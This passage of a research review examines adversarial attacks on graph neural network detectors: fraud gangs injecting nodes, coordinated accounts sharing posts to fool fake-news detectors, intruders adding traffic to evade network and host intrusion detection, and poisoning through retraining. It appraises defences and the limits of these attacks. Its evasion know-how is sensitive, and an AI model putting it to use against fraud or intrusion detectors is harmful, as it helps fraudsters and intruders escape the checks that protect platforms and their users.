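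The choice between direct and transferred attacks may not be the whole explanation. Ngo and colleagues also ran PR-BCD directly on the defended models and report only marginal differences from the version with a fixed surrogate. When an attacker can make so few changes, knowing the exact model may not help much. The transferred results are relevant to an outsider who can't see the victim model, while a developer who wants to know how bad an attack could get needs the direct results.

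On ogbn-products, SGA sometimes needed more than 11 GB of memory with a three-step surrogate and typically more than 32 GB with a four-step one, because the neighbourhood it extracts grows quickly with each step on a dense graph.

### What else changes along with size

None of these experiments varied the number of nodes alone, so they can't isolate the effect of size. The most obvious other difference between the graphs is average degree, which doesn't simply rise with size. Reddit's is almost 100, while the financial graph has ten times as many nodes and an average degree below seven. A large payment network's average degree could be closer to either.

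Link direction matters too. In an undirected graph, a new link changes the averages at both ends, so it can damage two predictions. In their attacks on single nodes, Geisler and colleagues treated ogbn-products and Papers100M as directed, so each link carried information only one way. The attacker then has to control the links that lead into the target. In a payment network, an account can send money to almost anyone but can't force a stranger to send money back, so the direction in which the model reads payments may decide whether the attack is possible.

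Cora's features are word lists, but ogbn-arxiv also differs here, with 128 continuous numbers for each paper, as does Reddit, with 602 for each post. A filter that deletes links between papers with no words in common has no direct equivalent on these graphs, because two lists of continuous numbers are always similar to some degree. A larger graph also gives the attacker more nodes to choose from, and so a better chance of finding one with extreme features that still resembles the target.

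Many models for large graphs train on a random sample of each node's neighbours, and some also sample when making predictions. Suppose that a target has 100 genuine neighbours at +1 and 26 hostile ones at −4, just enough to flip the full average. If the model instead averages the target with ten randomly chosen neighbours, the prediction flips when at least three of the ten are hostile, which happens in about a third of draws. Sampling would therefore weaken this attack but also make it unpredictable, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. The attacks on ogbn-products and Papers100M don't show how much this matters, because the GCN there processed the whole graph at once and PPRGo selects neighbours by PageRank instead of at random.

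The share of nodes with labels varies even more. The benchmark trains on 60% of the nodes and the financial model had labels for 13%, while many owners of large graphs have far fewer. This matters most for poisoning, because Metattack worked by altering the neighbourhoods of a few labelled nodes. PR-BCD's poisoning results come from retraining models on graphs altered by evasion attacks, and Wang and colleagues chose their changes with a heuristic. Neither method searches for the links that would most corrupt what the model learns, so a large graph with few labels could be much easier to poison than these results suggest.

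## Tests on fraud, social media and security data

Some companies run GNNs on graphs far larger than Papers100M, which has 111 million papers. Pinterest, where users save images called Pins to themed boards, based many of its recommendations on a GNN, PinSage, and has since built a successor. *OmniSage* (Badrinath, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes the successor's graph, which has 5.6 billion nodes and 63.5 billion links. Pinterest rebuilds this graph every day and computes new representations for over six billion Pins and boards.

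The model uses only some of the graph's links. Pinterest first removes links so that a node with d links keeps about d^0.86 of them. A node with 1,000 links keeps about 380, while nodes with few links keep them all. For each node, the model then uses at most 150 neighbours, chosen by short random walks. An attacker's link has an effect only if it survives both steps.

*GiGL* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Snapchat graph for recommending friends that has about 900 million users and 16.8 billion links. Some of the company's other graphs have more links. Snapchat mainly uses GNNs to recommend friends, videos and advertisements. It also uses their output as one input among several to other models, including ones that detect bad actors and violations of its guidelines.

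Deployed models may differ from those studied in research. Bahi (2026) concludes in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* that the designs at the top of public leaderboards are seldom deployed. However, Snapchat has used GraphSAGE and GAT, which are both common targets in attack papers.

Outside researchers can't test attacks on these companies' graphs, so they use smaller datasets from places where someone has a reason to cheat.

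### Gangs of fraudsters

In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) studied groups that try to get several fraudulent nodes classified as honest at once. The study used data on fake news articles, fake Yelp reviews, and false medical claims submitted to an unnamed insurance company. For the articles and reviews, the researchers inferred the groups from shared users, products and dates. The insurer's experts helped to group the claims.

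The MonTi attack added new nodes to the graph after the detector was trained, using a GCN as a surrogate to choose their links and features. The attacker could see the whole graph and some of the labels but not the detector. The three target detectors were GNNs designed to find fraudsters who hide among honest users.

| | News articles | Reviews | Insurance claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,488 | 45,900 | 122,792 |
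| Fraudulent nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| Average degree | 469 | 168 | 15 |
| Average gang size in the test set | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average nodes added per gang | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| Average links added per gang | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |
| Frauds missed by CARE-GNN, % | 48.0 → 88.4 | 29.8 → 55.6 | 16.4 → 18.6 |
| Frauds missed by PC-GNN, % | 55.6 → 89.4 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 16.2 → 19.8 |
| Frauds missed by GAGA, % | 21.7 → 41.3 | 28.0 → 29.6 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

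The added links were less than 0.1% of the total in each graph, but they came to about 200 per fraudulent article and over 400 per fraudulent review. On the insurance claims, where the attacker added only about 24 links per fraud, two of the three detectors hardly got worse.

Some of the detectors were also poor before anyone attacked them. PC-GNN missed more than half of the fake reviews, and an ordinary GCN missed 87%. Attacks on detectors that already miss most fraud are weak evidence of how an attack would affect a good detector.

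On the reviews, the attack was much weaker against two of the detectors when the attacker's surrogate was the same type as the victim, although a matching surrogate should have made it stronger. CARE-GNN missed 32% of frauds when the surrogate was another CARE-GNN, compared with 56% when it was a GCN. This is probably because gradients through these detectors are a poor guide for the attack, as they were for SVD-GCN. If so, a better attack could do more damage than the table shows.

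Choi and colleagues also report that large gangs are more dangerous. Among the articles, CARE-GNN missed 59% of frauds in the smallest groups after the attack and 99% in the largest. But their attack budget grows with the size of the gang and its neighbourhood. By their formula, the smallest groups could add one node each and the largest at least 50, so the comparison can't separate the effect of gang size from that of budget.

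My biggest doubt is whether an attacker could create the links that MonTi adds. The Yelp data links two reviews if they have the same author, give the same product the same rating, or discuss the same product in the same month, so a new review gets every link these rules produce. MonTi picks links individually, and there may be no set of reviews that would produce its graph. The attack also counts as a success if the original frauds escape detection, even if the detector catches every new node.

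### Manipulated sharing of fake news

The links are easier to interpret in *Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023). The graph joins Twitter users to the news posts they shared, so an attacker who controls an account can add a link by sharing a post. The attacker can't remove links, because the platform may keep a record of a share after the user deletes it.

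The study used posts that two fact-checking sources, Politifact and Gossipcop, had labelled real or fake. The Politifact graph has 276,277 users and 581 posts, and the Gossipcop graph has 565,660 users and 10,333 posts. The attacker knew the graph, the labels and the type of GNN, but not its trained parameters.

Wang and colleagues gave the attacker three kinds of account. Automated accounts were cheap and plentiful but had little influence. Paid human workers had more influence but were expensive and few, and partly automated accounts fell in between. On Politifact the attacker had 170 accounts, each of which could share between one and five more posts, with at most 350 new links in total. On Gossipcop the limits were 1,600 accounts and 3,000 new links.

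A program learned by trial and error which accounts should share which posts. The table shows the percentage of fake posts that each model classified as real afterwards, compared with the result of adding links at random.

| Model | Politifact, random | Politifact, learned | Gossipcop, random | Gossipcop, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45 | 92 | 28 | 64 |
| GAT | 14 | 33 | 6 | 21 |
| GraphSAGE | 13 | 28 | 25 | 36 |

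These percentages include posts that the model got wrong before the attack. GraphSAGE's error rate on Politifact was already about 20%, so the attack may have caused only a small part of its 28%. The GCN's was 13% before the attack, which clearly increased its errors.

Widely shared posts were much harder to disguise. In a separate test with ten of the most expensive accounts, the GCN misclassified 30% of the fake Politifact posts with fewer than ten shares, but only 6% of those with at least 100. The pattern was the same for the other models and on Gossipcop, and it agrees with the benchmark results on degree. But every post starts with few shares, so the detector is easiest to fool before a false story spreads, which is when a platform wants to catch it.

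### Intruders in a computer network

Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, began with what an intruder can do in practice. In their graphs, each node is an endpoint (a network address and port number), and each link is a communication between two endpoints. A GNN classifies the communications as normal or malicious.

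The study let the intruder add links to the graph, but not remove them, and only from machines the intruder already controlled. An intruder can make those machines send more traffic, but removing a link would require access to the equipment that records the traffic, which is usually well protected. Faking traffic from somebody else's machine is possible in principle, but many networks block it. The intruder didn't know the model's settings or parameters and chose the other end of each new link at random.

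Even so, adding one communication per compromised endpoint made a detector called E-GraphSAGE miss most of the malicious traffic in CTU-13, a dataset of traffic from infected computers. A second detector, which represents communications as nodes, was more resistant, but in most cases its detection rate fell below 50% once the intruder added more than five communications per endpoint.

Adding "one communication" per compromised endpoint is a larger change than it sounds, because the test graphs for the five types of infection in CTU-13 had between 201 and 13,755 such endpoints. The attack therefore added that many links, or a few per cent of all the traffic. But it is easy for an intruder to send traffic, whereas hundreds of social media accounts with a credible history are hard to obtain.

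In these results, the attacker's share of the traffic also seems to matter more than the number of additions. One type of attack in the second dataset, ToN-IoT, remained easy to detect, and Venturi and colleagues suggest that this was because it involved only 202 compromised endpoints. That can't be the full explanation, because detection of the Menti infection collapsed with 201. Menti's test graph was about eleven times smaller, so the same number of additions was a much larger share of the traffic. This is weak evidence, because it compares only two attacks, which also behave differently.

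Using a graph also helped detect intruders who changed properties of the malicious traffic itself, such as its duration or size. Under these changes, the average detection rate of a conventional model on CTU-13 fell to about 10%, while the rates of both GNNs hardly changed. Switching to a GNN therefore protects a company against this kind of manipulation but exposes it to another.

Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026), a team that includes three of the same researchers, tested a defence in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*. They trained E-GraphSAGE on ordinary traffic, then continued training with copies of normal communications moved to rarely used endpoints. For Menti, the detection rate averaged over the different attack sizes rose from 2.7% to 92.6%, and performance without an attack stayed about the same. Other cases improved less, and no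 hardened detector caught everything.

The training examples closely resemble the attack used in the test, and the attacker did not adapt to the new training. Galli and colleagues warn that, for this reason, adversarial training can give a false sense of robustness.

### Intruders on a single computer

Other detectors monitor one computer at a time by building a provenance graph, which records how programs, files and network connections affect one another. *SoK* (2026), a review of these systems, reports that an earlier study evaded every graph-based detector it tested by disguising intrusions as normal activity, without weakening the intrusions. Some of those detectors were not GNNs, so the result concerns graph-based detection in general.

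A newer detector did better. *ProvAgent* (2026) reports stable detection on one public dataset under the same attack, run with the earlier researchers' released code. That code predates *ProvAgent*, so this is another test against an attack that was not adapted to the defence.

An intruder on a host may also be able to remove links, which the network study ruled out. *SoK* points out that attackers can delete or falsify records, and that most detectors of this type are designed on the assumption that they won't. Whether an attacker can remove links therefore depends on who controls the machine that keeps the records.

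### Changing a matrix and changing the world

In the citation experiments, an attacker adds a link by changing a 0 to a 1 in a matrix. A real attacker has to open an account, share a post or send a payment, and can't be sure that the operator's graph will then include the desired link.

Accounts cost money, and an operator can raise the price by requiring a phone number, a deposit or proof of identity. This weakens attacks that need many new nodes. On the news graph, MonTi added more than four articles for every fake article it tried to hide, and an attacker would have to publish them all and keep them online.

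Rate limits matter when each account needs many links. MonTi's new nodes in the review graph had about 83 links each, which would stand out on a site that restricts new users. Such a limit would hardly affect the fake-news attack, in which no account shared more than five extra posts. Rate limits may also give the attacker time to spread the activity over more accounts.

The passage of time can also help the operator. Snapchat replaced its friendship graph with one that links only users who have interacted recently. It did this to improve recommendations, but the change also removes fake friendships with no continuing activity.

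Keeping the graph secret is a less reliable defense. Outsiders can't see who messages whom on Snapchat, so they couldn't compute most of the attacks in this literature. But the network intruders chose their new links at random and still succeeded, and an attacker doesn't need to know the graph's structure if almost any additional link does harm.

Hiding the labels may help even less. Sharma, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks*, note that a company's labels are often private and that an attacker may not even know what the model predicts. Their attack needs to see the graph, but it doesn't need the labels or knowledge of what the model predicts. It changes the target's neighbourhood as much as it can, using only links among the target and a limited set of accessible nodes, and it still did serious damage.

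Some operators also reveal their predictions without meaning to. If a platform suspends accounts soon after its detector flags them, fraudsters can learn by trial and error what avoids detection. Delaying some suspensions would make this feedback less useful, but it would also leave fraudulent accounts active for longer.

Other detectors limit the harm from a successful attack. If a GNN and a text model each catch 80% of fraud and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 4%. If an attack then makes the GNN useless, the text model still catches 80%, but the share missed rises from 4% to 20%. The mistakes of real detectors overlap, so the pair would miss more than 4% even before the attack.

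Sharing one GNN between products could expose them to the same attack. Snapchat reuses representations from its friend-recommendation system to detect bad actors, so an attacker who distorts an account's friendships could affect both systems with the same links.

### When retraining helps the attacker

The experiments give little support for regular retraining as a defence. Retraining could help if changes computed against one version of a model failed on the next, but most of Geisler and colleagues' single-node attacks on ogbn-arxiv still worked after retraining.

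Retraining helps if the new data include correctly labelled attacks, which is the idea behind the defence for E-GraphSAGE. For example, an insurer whose investigators confirm each fraud can train its next model on the frauds the last one missed.

If an operator labels every account it hasn't caught as honest, a successful evasion attack also poisons the training data for the next update, even if the fraudsters never planned that. Suppose there are 1,000 fraudulent accounts. If the detector finds 900, the next model trains on 100 frauds labelled "honest". If an attack lets 400 escape, the next model trains on 400 false labels.

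Some deployed systems learn preferences from what users do, which is sensible but lets anyone with an account add to the training data. Snapchat has trained its friend-recommendation model on new friendships as examples of good matches, and Pinterest trains on records of what people save and click.

Choi and colleagues left poisoning out of their study because the training data is so large that poisoning it would take a lot of resources. That argument is reasonable for an attacker who wants to lower accuracy everywhere, but much weaker for one who wants to protect a few accounts, since the backdoor experiments on ogbn-arxiv succeeded with only a tiny share of the nodes poisoned. Neither the fraud study nor the fake-news study tested what happens when the detector retrains on the attacker's data, and the network studies also attacked only trained models.

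An operator can reduce the risk by training only on labels that people have checked, or by waiting until fraud has had time to come to light. Both make the model slower to learn about new kinds of fraud. Separately, rebuilding the graph every day, as Pinterest does, lets new links affect predictions within about a day, even if the model's weights stay the same.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

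None of these studies documents an attack on a GNN in service. The researchers altered stored data and ran the detectors themselves.

Choi and colleagues do describe similar behaviour by fraudsters, who connect to honest users or imitate them to avoid notice. CARE-GNN was built to deal with this. The "clean" fraud graphs therefore probably contain some successful camouflage already, which may partly explain why the detectors missed so many frauds before the simulated attacks began. But these fraudsters may only want to deceive customers or investigators, and may not know that a GNN is involved.

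A lack of public reports would be weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A fraud that escapes because of planted links looks like any other missed fraud. To tell the difference, the operator would have to discover the fraud later, reconstruct the graph as it was at the time, and check whether the prediction changes without the suspicious links. When the GNN is one of several signals, it is also hard to tell which one failed. A company that found an attack would have little reason to publish it, since the details could embarrass it and help other fraudsters.
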